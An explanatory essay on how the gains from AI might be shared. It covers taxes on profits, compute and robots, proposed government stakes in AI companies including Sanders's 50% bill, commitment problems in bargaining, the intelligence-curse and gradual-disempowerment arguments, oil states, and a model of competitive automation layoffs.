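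Joao Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles found in *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (2022) that a robot tax is worth having only while today's routine workers, who can't easily change occupation, are still working. Firms can avoid the tax by using machines that the law doesn't count as robots.

| Tax on | Who mostly bears it | How firms avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Profit | Owners, if the profit is rent | Booking profit abroad; deducting investment |
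| Compute | Chip makers and owners in a shortage, users later | Using data centres abroad |
| Tokens | The laboratory, if untaxed open models compete; otherwise users | Running open models privately |
| Robots | Firms that automate and their customers | Choosing machines outside the definition |

Growiec and colleagues describe a proposal in which countries cap the total production of compute and robots, auction the production permits and pay the proceeds to citizens. Permits are harder to evade than taxes on profits because a company has to buy them before it builds anything. The proposal would need most countries with data centres to agree and to check on one another. A country can tax land without such an agreement because land can't be moved, but they cite an estimate that natural resources account for less than 5% of income.

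### Shares instead of taxes

A shareholder owns part of the whole company, wherever it books its profit, so profit shifting can't reduce the shareholder's claim. The US tax rate on company profits is 21%, which leaves shareholders 79 cents of each dollar. A 5% stake would give the government about 4 cents of each dollar of profit, as if it had raised that company's tax rate to 25%. A 50% stake would be equivalent to a tax rate of about 60%.

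The US government took its best-known recent stake, in the chip maker Intel, in August 2025. It received 433 million new shares, just under 10% of the company, in return for $8.9 billion, most of it grants that an earlier law had already promised Intel for building factories. It paid $20.47 a share when the market price was $24.80, for an immediate paper gain of about $1.9 billion. The government got no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most questions.

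Intel had little choice, because it had begun building in the expectation of the grants and Trump had demanded two weeks earlier that its chief executive resign. This was hold-up by a state, as when a host country threatens a data centre after it has been built. By 2026 the administration held shares in more than a dozen companies, according to the American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank. It had used defence and chip laws to acquire shares, and had converted some government loans into shares.

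### The talks with AI companies

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pressed the Trump administration for about a year to consider a public stake in AI companies, according to Axios' *Trump* (2026). In April 2026 OpenAI published a proposal for a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI's growth. On 2 June Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to take a 50% stake in the largest AI companies, according to Fortune (2026). Within days Trump endorsed the general idea of the public as a partner.

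U.S. officials were discussing shares that AI companies would give up voluntarily, with the returns perhaps going to households as a dividend, according to NOTUS's *Senior U.S. Officials Eye Government Shares in AI Giants*. Industry supporters talked about stakes of 1% to 5%. In early July, The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI reportedly proposes handing US government 5 percent stake* (2026) carried a report that OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5%. Altman wanted the other leading AI companies to do the same, according to Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*.

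Two members of Trump's cabinet disagreed about where the shares should go. Semafor's *Trump advisers weigh structure of AI stakes* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent favours putting them into Trump Accounts, the investment accounts for children that opened in July 2026, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick prefers a national wealth fund. The Treasury has since agreed to accept donated shares for the children's accounts, but only in publicly traded companies.

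How a public stake is distributed greatly affects who gains. OpenAI was worth $852 billion in its March funding round, so a 5% stake would be worth about $43 billion. Split among roughly 73 million American children, it would give each a single payment of about $580. Held in a fund that paid out 5% of its value each year, it would give every US resident about $6 a year.

The White House had released no details of the idea by July, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026), published at the end of August.

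### Sanders's 50% bill

The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate on 18 June 2026, would apply to any company with more than $200 million a year in sales from AI services, AI data centres, AI chips or advanced robots. Each would have to issue enough new shares to give the Treasury half of the company. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million to the Treasury, so existing owners would keep their shares but own half as much of the company.

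The fund could not sell the shares. Congress could spend 5% of the fund's average value each year on payments to the public, health care, education and housing. A seven-member commission would vote the shares and put its representatives on company boards, with instructions to promote worker welfare, public safety and fair competition even when that went against the company's financial interests. Companies with other lines of business would have to separate them from their AI business within 90 days. A company that moved its headquarters abroad would in most cases still count as American if its old shareholders kept more than half of it, or if its managers and much of its business stayed in the United States.

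A less visible clause in the bill would make it expensive for AI companies to raise money by selling shares. Whenever a company issued new shares, even to pay its staff, it would have to give the fund an equal number. Suppose a company is worth $100 billion after the first transfer, with 200 million shares at $500, half of them held by the fund. To raise $10 billion, it would normally sell 20 million shares. Under the bill, it would have to sell about 22 million and give the fund another 22 million, and the share price would drop to $450. The private owners' original shares would lose $5 billion in value, and the fund's holding would gain $5 billion. Companies would probably borrow instead, which would make them more fragile.

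The sales threshold creates a similar problem. A company worth $10 billion with $199 million of AI sales would owe nothing, but another $2 million of sales would cost its owners $5 billion. Some companies would sell themselves or stop growing just below the threshold.

Congress has not passed the bill, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. It was unlikely to become law under a Republican Congress, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). Companies or their shareholders might also challenge it in court. The Constitution requires the federal government to pay for property it takes and to divide taxes on property itself among the states by population, which probably explains why the bill describes its levy as an excise on AI activity.

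### What each resident would get

Sanders expects the fund to start with about $7 trillion and pay every American more than $1,000 a year, according to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. The companies covered would therefore be worth about $14 trillion, nearly four times the combined value of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, which owns Elon Musk's AI company xAI. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Joins a Massive AI IPO Pipeline Now Worth $3.6 Trillion* (2026) put Anthropic at $965 billion and SpaceX at about $1.8 trillion. Chip makers and the AI businesses of the big technology companies must make up most of the rest of the $14 trillion.

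The payments below assume 342 million residents and no costs. The last column assumes the fund pays out 5% of its value, as Sanders proposes. The column before it assumes 1%, which is closer to what large American companies pay in dividends.

| Stake | Value | Yearly payment at 1% | Yearly payment at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of OpenAI | $43 billion | $1.25 | $6 |
| 5% of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX | $181 billion | $5 | $26 |
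| 50% of the same three | $1.8 trillion | $53 | $264 |
| 5% of all companies in Sanders's estimate | $700 billion | $20 | $102 |
| 50% of all companies in Sanders's estimate | $7 trillion | $205 | $1,023 |

The payout rate matters because the fund couldn't sell shares. To pay out $350 billion a year, it would have to receive that much in dividends, which would require the companies to distribute a total of $700 billion. NVIDIA, the most profitable of them, earns about $310 billion a year before tax at its latest rate. The laboratories lose money, and Sanders has acknowledged that many AI companies are not yet profitable. A fund that could sell a few shares each year would pay out far more in the early years.

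All of these sums are far below a wage. If the public held a 50% stake and was paid 5% of its value each year, the companies would have to be worth about $137 trillion, roughly four times annual US output, to give each resident $10,000 a year. With a 5% stake, they would have to be worth ten times as much. Companies might reach such values if AI did most work, but the money would arrive only after many people had lost their wages.

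The payments would also vary from year to year. Alaska has paid residents a dividend from an oil-funded investment fund for decades, and according to Sanders's bill, the dividend fell from $3,284 in 2022 to $1,312 in 2023 and $1,000 in 2025.

Residents of other countries would get nothing from an American fund, but their governments can buy shares at the market price, as Norway has done with its oil money. Norway's fund holds about $2 trillion for fewer than 6 million people and owns part of almost every large listed AI company. Buying shares this way requires savings but no leverage over AI companies. Britain's sovereign AI fund, which the Congressional Research Service puts at £500 million, has about £7 per resident to invest.

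### Why a company would offer its own shares

Altman says the purpose of a government stake in OpenAI is to let Americans share in AI's success. *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*, a discussion published by the Council on Foreign Relations, raises other possible motives, including winning over the public or the president and securing government contracts. Outsiders would find it hard to separate these motives, but the arithmetic shows that some of them cannot be the full explanation.

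Fear of Sanders's bill is a weak explanation for Altman's proposal. Giving away 5% of OpenAI to avoid a 50% loss would benefit its owners only if the gift cut the chance of that loss by at least 10 percentage points, and the bill was unlikely to pass to begin with. Altman had also been making the proposal long before Sanders announced his bill. Avoiding ordinary regulation is no better an explanation. If a new rule would cost the company a tenth of its value, the gift would be worthwhile only if it cut the chance of that rule by at least 50 percentage points.

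The owners would break even if goodwill from the deal raised the company's value by just over 5%, for example by speeding up permits or winning customers. The deal could also lower the company's borrowing costs. If lenders concluded that the government would not let a company it partly owned go bankrupt, and charged 1 percentage point less interest on $400 billion of debt, the company would save $4 billion a year and recover the cost of the gift in about 11 years.

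Altman's wish for the other companies to join also fits a commercial motive. AI is unpopular in the United States, and a more popular industry would help every AI company, including those that had given nothing, so each would rather let a competitor give. If all gave 5%, none would be at a disadvantage. But someone who simply wanted a large public fund would make the same request. Semafor found that the idea was a very hard sell in most of the industry beyond OpenAI. Sanders told NPR's *Sen. Bernie Sanders wants to give Americans more control over AI* that Altman himself was "not enthusiastic" about a 50% stake.

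Anthropic has supported sharing the gains but has not publicly offered shares. A person familiar with the matter told NOTUS in June that the company was not discussing equity with the administration. That month Dario Amodei wrote that if AI permanently lowered the demand for labour, a significant part of the workforce would probably need long-term income support. He suggested funding this through taxes on relevant companies or a higher capital gains tax, and mentioned a capital account for everyone as another option. Sanders's bill cites Anthropic as having proposed a sovereign wealth fund. Anthropic had listed such a fund in 2025 as one of several options for severe disruption, a weaker commitment than offering its own stock.

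Taxes and gifts also differ in who sets the amount. Congress would set the tax rate for every company, but a company that volunteers shares chooses the percentage, the timing and whether the shares carry votes. In June, the proposals were 5% for a gift and 50% for a tax.

### Whether an owner can regulate freely

A 2% government stake in a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion and would give the government a reason to help the company grow (Axios, *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom*, 2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren worries that a government with such a stake would rescue failing AI companies and go easy on safety rules, according to Quartz.

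Taxation already gives the government an interest in AI companies' profits, much as owning shares would. If a safety rule delayed new models and reduced an AI company's profit by $10 billion, the Treasury would lose $2.1 billion in tax. It would lose another $0.4 billion if it held a 5% stake, or another $4 billion if it held 50%. A small stake therefore adds little to the government's existing reasons to be lenient, though it adds a new reason to favour companies it holds shares in over their rivals. Household dividends could matter more. A payment of $26 a year would win few votes, but millions of people who relied on $1,000 a year might vote against a government whose rules reduced it.

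Bailouts don't depend on ownership either. The government rescued the insurer AIG and General Motors in 2008 and 2009, though it had owned no shares in them. Sanders's bill bars the fund from rescuing AI companies, but Congress could still rescue them with other money.

Experience abroad is mixed on whether governments strictly regulate companies they own shares in. Norway owns 67% of the oil company Equinor, taxes it heavily and regulates it strictly, with different public bodies doing each job. The German state of Lower Saxony has 20% of the votes at Volkswagen and two seats on its supervisory board. American authorities, not German ones, exposed the company's cheating on diesel emissions in 2015, and the state's premier sent Volkswagen his speech about the scandal to check before he gave it. But Germany's federal government, which was responsible for emissions tests, owned no Volkswagen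 shares, so public ownership can't fully explain its leniency.

Sanders's bill would use public ownership to regulate AI companies. The commission would hold exactly half the votes, enough to block any decision that needs a majority of shareholders but not enough to pass one alone. Sanders described the aim as giving the public "the ability to stand up and say no". This would be a much stronger form of control over AI development than anything a union has won, and the public would have it even if the fund never paid a dividend.

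The commission would also own half of both the buyer and the seller in many deals. If a chip designer raised its prices, for example, the fund would gain as much from the designer as it lost from the AI businesses that buy its chips. The bill forbids the commission to coordinate competitors, but the American Action Forum doubts that anyone could enforce this when the commission's representatives on every board have the same instructions. Those representatives might make the public safer by all voting to slow the release of dangerous models. But if they all voted to protect the value of the fund, customers would pay more for AI and get only part of the money back as a dividend.

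## Why bargains over future gains can fail

Wealth funds, profit taxes and dividends would pay people mostly in the future, when AI earns far more than it does now. Workers and voters have to negotiate these promises while they still have something to withhold, but they may have lost that leverage by the time the payments are due. This can create a commitment problem, in which a deal that would benefit both sides fails because one side could break its promise once it becomes stronger.

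### Forty now or forty later

Suppose an economy produces 100 this year and 300 in a later year, when AI does all the work. With no interest, money is worth the same in both years. Workers can stop 40 of this year's output by striking, but none of the later output. The owners would pay up to 40 to prevent a strike. For simplicity, suppose the workers can get the full 40 rather than the 20 an even split would give them.

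The owners can pay the workers 40 from this year's output or promise them 40 from the later output, which is 13.3% of it. They may prefer to pay later because they want the cash for data centres. Suppose they have already signed contracts to spend 90 of this year's 100 on data centres. They can then pay the workers only 10 now and promise another 30, or 10% of the later output.

| | Workers get now | Workers get later | Owners keep, including what they invest |
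|---|---|---|---|
| Cash now | 40 | 0 | 360 |
| Promise of 13.3%, kept | 0 | 40 | 360 |
| 10 now and a promise of 10%, kept | 10 | 30 | 360 |
| 10 now and a promise of 10%, broken | 10 | 0 | 390 |
| Strike | 0 | 0 | 360 |

In the later year, the owners gain 30 by breaking the promise, and the workers can't stop them. Workers who expect this still have little choice, because a strike can't win cash that the owners have already committed. Investing early therefore strengthens the owners' bargaining position, even if they don't intend it to.

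The owners could also borrow 30 from a bank and pay the workers at once. The bank would lend because a court would make the owners repay. But a court could also make the owners honour a written contract with the workers, so private promises can bind in a country with reliable courts. It is harder to make a binding promise when the stronger side can change the law, as a government can, or when owners have enough influence to get it changed.

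### Fighting before the balance shifts

Political scientists developed the idea of the commitment problem to explain wars. War destroys things both sides want, so there should always be a settlement that both prefer to fighting. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) gives two main reasons why rational governments might still fight. They may hide how strong or determined they are, or they may be unable to trust each other to keep a settlement because no higher authority can enforce it.

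Suppose two countries dispute territory that yields 100 a year, and a war would permanently destroy a tenth of its value. One country has a 70% chance of winning now, so fighting is worth 63 a year to it on average and 27 to its rival. Both would prefer a permanent split of 65 to 35 to war. But the rival is growing, and next year its own chance of winning will be 70%. It could then get 63 a year by fighting, so the declining country can expect to keep at most 37. If the declining country cares enough about the future, it will attack now.

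Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) shows that when both countries are patient and a war would destroy a tenth of the territory's value, a shift of just over 11 percentage points in the chance of winning is enough to cause a war. In Fearon's account, the declining country fears "the peace it will have to accept" once its rival is stronger, not necessarily an attack.

German leaders in 1914 feared that Russia's growing army would let it push harder in the Balkans. Fearon thinks this fear made them more willing to risk a war, though it probably didn't cause the war by itself. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands near Leningrad, partly because it expected Stalin to use them to demand more, and the Soviet Union then invaded.

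Powell's reasoning applies to any dispute in which one side can secure a lasting gain now, at some cost. Suppose the workers in the earlier example could use a general strike to force the owners to hand over 40% of their shares. The strike would destroy 40 of this year's output of 100. The workers would get 120 of the later output, and the owners would keep 60 now and 180 later. Both sides would do better with no strike and a binding promise to pay the workers 130 later, which would leave the owners with 270 in total instead of 240. But if no promise can bind, the owners can offer at most this year's 100. The workers would get more by striking, so they strike.

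The deal could work if the workers could still strike the following year and output was 100 again. The owners could pay 100 in the first year and the rest in the second, when the workers could strike if they weren't paid. Deals are therefore more likely to fail when power shifts quickly. If AI took over most work within a year or two, the owners would have few chances to pay workers not to strike.

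### Votes as a lasting promise

Britain's elite gave the vote to more people in 1832, 1867 and 1884, although it could expect the new voters to raise its taxes. Taxes rose from about 8% of national output in 1867 to 19% in 1927. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, argue that the elite feared a revolution and that promising to share its wealth would not have prevented one, because the elite could have stopped paying once the danger passed. Giving people the vote let them set future taxes.

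Suppose the poor could gain 4 a year each from a revolution, and the elite could give them up to 10 a year through taxes. If the poor are organised enough to revolt in only one year out of ten, the elite will pay only in those years. The poor can then expect about 1 a year, so they revolt unless they get the vote, which brings them 10 every year. If they can revolt in six years out of ten, they can expect 6 a year without the vote, so they accept the payments.

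A group with only a brief chance to make threats needs a lasting transfer of power, while a group that can always make threats can settle for money. Acemoglu and Robinson think this may explain why Germany, which had the strongest socialist party at the time, set up a welfare state. Workers facing transformative AI would be closer to the first case, since they may not get another chance to strike.

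The historical evidence is suggestive. The revolutions of 1848 in France and parts of Germany preceded reforms in Denmark, Luxembourg, Belgium and the Netherlands, but many large demonstrations elsewhere brought no obvious reform, according to Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation*. Changing values and competition within the elite may also explain the reforms. *Why did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2018) corrects the formal result, and *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020) comments on that correction.

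The original model's most important assumption for AI is that nobody can take the vote away again. Acemoglu and Robinson justify it by saying that excluding people is relatively difficult once they have votes and parties. But this was difficult partly because those people could strike, riot or refuse to serve in the army. If AI made such resistance harmless, people would lose a threat that helped them win the vote and keep it.

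### The claim that states will stop needing their people

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, argue that governments and companies will lose their reasons to invest in ordinary people once AI does the work. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, reach a similar conclusion about the economy, culture and the state. Their arguments about the state share most of these premises:

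1. Governments look after people largely because they need them as taxpayers, workers, soldiers and officials, or because people can remove them from power.
2. AI will do most of this work better or more cheaply, and governments and companies that refuse to use it will fall behind.
3. Government revenue will come mainly from AI companies instead of from people's work.
4. Governments that don't depend on their people's work tend to neglect them.
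5. AI surveillance and automated police and armies will make protest and revolt much less effective.
6. Elections and laws won't protect people for long once governments have no other reason to respond to them.

If all six hold, people lose their share of the gains and any means of winning it back. Neither argument requires AI systems to plot a takeover. Drago and Laine mostly expect power to go to a few people who control AI, whereas Kulveit and colleagues think even those people could lose control, because officials would rely on AI to write and interpret laws and advise on which to pass.

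Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today but have less and less influence over what the economy produces and what governments do. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs, perhaps because AI companies outbid them for land and energy. A universal basic income could prevent absolute disempowerment for a time without preventing relative disempowerment.

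The claim about revenue is the easiest to check. Taxes on companies supplied 11.5% of government revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, according to Drago and Laine. Oil supplies about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. Drago and Laine suggest watching whether the share from company taxes in other countries moves towards the oil states' figures. But a government that taxes AI companies heavily could still depend on its people for soldiers and officials, and shareholders would still pay tax on what they spend. A change in revenue alone would therefore be weak evidence that people had lost their leverage.

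### Oil states

Oil states are the closest existing test of the fourth premise, because their governments can live off income that needs little local labour. *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (Ross, 2015) reviews hundreds of studies on whether natural wealth harms government. According to Ross's *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, oil's main harms are that it helps authoritarian governments survive, increases some kinds of corruption, and in poorer countries can be linked to violent conflict. These findings support the idea that easy revenue frees rulers from depending on their people, but they are better evidence about existing dictatorships than about established democracies.

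Rulers with similar oil wealth have also treated their people very differently. Eibl and Hertog (2024), in *From Rents to Welfare*, compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea, which both received slightly over $8,000 per person a year in natural-resource income between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths were still 109 per thousand in 2010, and the president's small circle kept most of the money.

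Eibl and Hertog attribute Oman's generosity to the threat of rebellion in the 1960s and 1970s, and a test across many countries supports the link between such threats and welfare spending. Dependence on people's work can't explain the difference, so the fourth premise is too strong as it stands. But this makes the fifth premise more important, because if Oman's ruler shared the oil money out of fear of rebellion, a ruler whose drones could defeat any rebellion would have less reason to share.

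Drago and Laine use this point to reject revolt as a lasting remedy, and add that a government that has bought peace can return to repression. Their prediction about drones and surveillance is plausible, but it can't be tested on the oil states because rulers there still need human soldiers, who can refuse orders.

There may also be a long period before governments have such machines. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for assuming that AI keeps advancing without interruption while people lose power. Mass unemployment could lead to strikes or election wins for parties that want to restrict AI, while people still run the power stations and the army. But people would need a lasting victory to prevent their loss of power permanently.

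### Norway and the pensioners

Norway avoided the problems of other oil states. It saved oil money in its public fund and has some of the world's highest living standards. Steinar Holden, an economist who advised its finance ministry, doubts that other countries can easily copy Norway. When it found oil, Norway had been a stable democracy since 1905, with capable officials and little corruption. Drago and Laine also cite a 2019 study in which most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, while those already fairly democratic did not.

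Norway shows that a democracy can share a windfall without being corrupted by it, so the sixth premise is doubtful for countries with strong institutions, at least for one kind of unearned revenue. But about 70% of Norway's public revenue comes from other sources, and the country still needs its people to run hospitals, schools and businesses. Its experience therefore doesn't show whether a democracy could do the same if nobody needed its people's work.

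Pensioners are a more direct test because most of them don't work, so they couldn't hurt the economy much by striking. But they vote in large numbers. In the 2020 US election, 76% of citizens aged 65 to 74 voted, compared with 51% of those aged 18 to 24. In almost every year since 2011, Britain has raised its state pension by the highest of inflation, wage growth and 2.5%. Votes can therefore secure income for people with little economic leverage.

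The comparison has limits. Younger workers pay for pensions, but many of them want the system to survive because they have parents and expect to grow old. The owners of AI companies would have no similar reason to expect to need a basic income. Pensioners' votes have also failed to protect them from outsiders with leverage. After 2010, Greece cut pensions repeatedly, despite protests and changes of government, because it needed money from foreign lenders who demanded cuts. A country that depended on a foreign AI supplier could be in a similar position.

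However, governments support pensioners, which makes it hard to accept that they only look after people whose work they need. Drago and Laine's argument is strongest where elections are already weak. In a working democracy, it holds only if AI would also damage elections, for example by concentrating money and control of information. Kulveit and colleagues argue that it would, because companies would grow richer by replacing people and spend some of the money on influencing politics and culture, which would make it easier to replace more people.

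### Devices that might make a promise bind

Fearon suggests that a rising country can address the commitment problem in wars by giving away some of the sources of its new strength, so that it can't exploit its rival later. Companies and governments could similarly hand over control of AI now, as well as promising money. Transfers of money also have to be large enough. *Sharing Oil Rents and Political Violence* (Cordella and Onder, 2020) finds that giving away a large share of oil wealth can prevent conflict, while giving away a small share can trigger it. It also finds that direct payments to people prevent conflict better than payments to local governments.

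People who already own shares don't depend on anyone's promise to transfer them later. Under Samsung's ten-year share plan, for example, the shares workers have already received are safer than those due in later years. Ordinary shares also carry the same rights whoever owns them, so a government that wanted to cancel small holdings would have to single them out or alarm rich shareholders too.

People can lose direct ownership by selling. In 1992 Russia began giving citizens vouchers they could exchange for shares in state companies. Many were short of money and sold their vouchers cheaply, and much of Russian industry ended up with managers and a few wealthy buyers. A ban on selling would prevent this, but people would then depend on whoever enforced the ban and voted the shares.

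A constitution is harder to change than an ordinary law, but it may leave part of a bargain unprotected. Since 1976, Alaska's constitution has protected the principal of the state's oil fund, but not the yearly dividend to residents. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for the dividend, cutting it from roughly $2,050 to $1,022 per person. The state's supreme court upheld the veto the following year. The fund's principal survived, but legislators now decide each year how much residents get.

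A constitution that also guaranteed the dividend would be stronger, but a large enough majority could still amend it, or a government could appoint judges who read it differently. These rules therefore protect better against a temporary majority than against a lasting change in who holds power, which is the danger that Drago and Laine describe.

Independent trustees can manage a fund for the public without taking orders from ministers, but a government can take over the fund by changing the law that created it. Ireland set up a pension reserve fund in 2001 under an independent commission, and the law barred withdrawals before 2025. During the banking crisis, parliament changed the law and the government directed the fund to put more than €20 billion into two struggling banks, though some of that rescue may have been in the public's interest.

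A fund based in several countries would be harder to seize, because no single parliament could change its rules. But the country where the AI companies had their headquarters could still stop them from paying it. The wealth funds that American politicians have proposed would be easier to seize, because Congress alone could change their rules.

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposes that AI companies sign a contract to give away part of any future profits above a very high threshold, such as 1% of world output. That threshold is now well over $1 trillion a year, more than three times NVIDIA's current profit. A company that thinks it is unlikely to reach such profits gives up little by signing, so it may agree now to terms it would refuse later.

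A company can undo a contract like this by persuading whoever has the right to enforce it to accept something else. OpenAI made a comparable promise in 2019, when it limited its first investors to 100 times their money and assigned anything above that to its nonprofit parent. When it reorganised in October 2025, it removed the limit and the nonprofit received about 26% of the shares instead. The attorneys general of California and Delaware did not block the change. The new stake may become very valuable, but it replaced a claim on almost all of the most extreme profits.

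None of these devices binds a party that can rewrite the law and ignore the courts. They make breaking a promise slower and more visible, and they work better in combination. For example, a fund that holds voting shares under a constitutional rule could be looted only by changing the constitution or taking control of the fund. The delay helps only if people can still respond, so any device is more reliable if the people it protects keep their votes and some control over the technology. The Intelligence Curse proposes spreading AI tools that keep people economically useful, on the grounds that institutions alone would probably not be stable.

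### When the people who lose aren't at the table

Bargains can also fail because they leave out people the outcome affects. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, model firms that lay off workers who are also customers. Each firm saves all the wages of the workers it replaces but bears only part of the resulting fall in sales, because those workers also bought from its competitors.

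In the paper's illustrative example, converted to dollars, seven firms pay $50,000 for each job, and AI can do the job for $15,000, which saves $35,000. A laid-off worker recovers 30% of the lost pay from other work or benefits, and so loses $35,000. The worker would have spent half of that on the industry's products, so each layoff costs the seven firms a combined $17,500 in sales. The firm that lays off the worker loses only $2,500 of those sales.

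AI is also harder to fit to some jobs than to others. Suppose the cost of converting a job rises steadily from nothing for the easiest to $50,000 for the hardest. Automating a job saves a firm $35,000 but reduces its own sales by $2,500, so each firm converts jobs until the next one would cost $32,500, which means automating 65% of them. If the seven firms chose together, they would count the full $17,500 loss in their combined sales and stop at 35%.

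If all firms automate 65% of their work, each firm's profit rises by about $800 per original job. If they all automated 35%, each firm's profit would rise by about $3,100 per original job, and more workers would keep their jobs. But each firm does better by automating 65% whatever its competitors do, so knowing about the problem doesn't help them avoid it. The gap between how much firms automate and what would be best for them together widens as the number of firms grows. A monopolist would choose the most profitable level of automation because it would bear the whole loss in sales.

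#### Why bargaining doesn't close the gap

A firm's own workers can negotiate severance pay, which makes layoffs more expensive and gives laid-off workers more to spend. With severance of $10,000 per job, the firms would automate about 46% of jobs, although 25% would then be best for them collectively. This narrows the gap from 30 percentage points to 21. Closing it entirely would take severance of $35,000, which would use up the whole saving and end automation.

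The remaining loss falls on the owners of other firms, who take no part in the talks between a firm and its staff. Workers at those other firms who keep their jobs at the same pay have no reason to intervene.

Suppose four of the seven firms agreed to limit automation for their joint benefit. They would automate 50% of jobs, and the other three would stay at 65%. The four would gain about $1,400 per original job from automation, while the three outsiders would gain about $2,300, because they benefit from the others' restraint without giving up any savings. A member of the group would earn more by leaving it. An agreement among all seven would solve the problem, but each would still be tempted to cheat, and firms can't easily check how many jobs the others have automated. Such an agreement might also break competition law.

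Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that only a tax on automation fully corrects the problem. In this example, the right tax is $15,000 per automated job, equal to the sales that each layoff costs the other six firms. A tax on profits or an equal payment to everyone would not change how many jobs the firms automate, although it could still help people who lost their jobs. Giving workers a share of profits only partly corrects the problem.

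#### Where the model is open to challenge

The result depends on owners spending much less than workers. In the example, each layoff costs the worker $35,000 and saves the firm $35,000 before the cost of fitting AI to the job. Sales fall because the basic model assumes owners spend none of the saving on the industry's products. If they spent half of it there, as workers do, sales wouldn't fall and the gap would disappear. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge this in an extension of the model, and they reasonably expect owners to spend a smaller share of their income than workers. But owners who don't spend their profits usually invest them, and investments such as data centres also create jobs and sales. A central bank can also lower interest rates when spending falls.

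The assumption that workers spend half their pay in a single industry is also extreme. If they spent 5%, the gap would be about 3 percentage points instead of 30. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas reply that other industries would then lose the remaining sales, so looking at one industry understates the problem. That is fair, but a model of the whole economy would also have to include everything owners buy and invest in.

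The outcome also depends on how quickly laid-off workers find new jobs. If they recovered all their former pay, there would be no gap, and if they moved to better-paid jobs, firms would automate too little. The model measures losses in money, and Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas accept that this understates the benefit people get when AI makes goods cheaper and they can buy more with the same income.

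The model implies that profits could fall while firms lay off large numbers of workers. Neither had happened across the US economy by late 2026, when profits were a record share of income. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas expect to see the effect only if AI displaces more workers, and faster, than it has so far. They would look for it first in customer support, software services and the back offices of banks.
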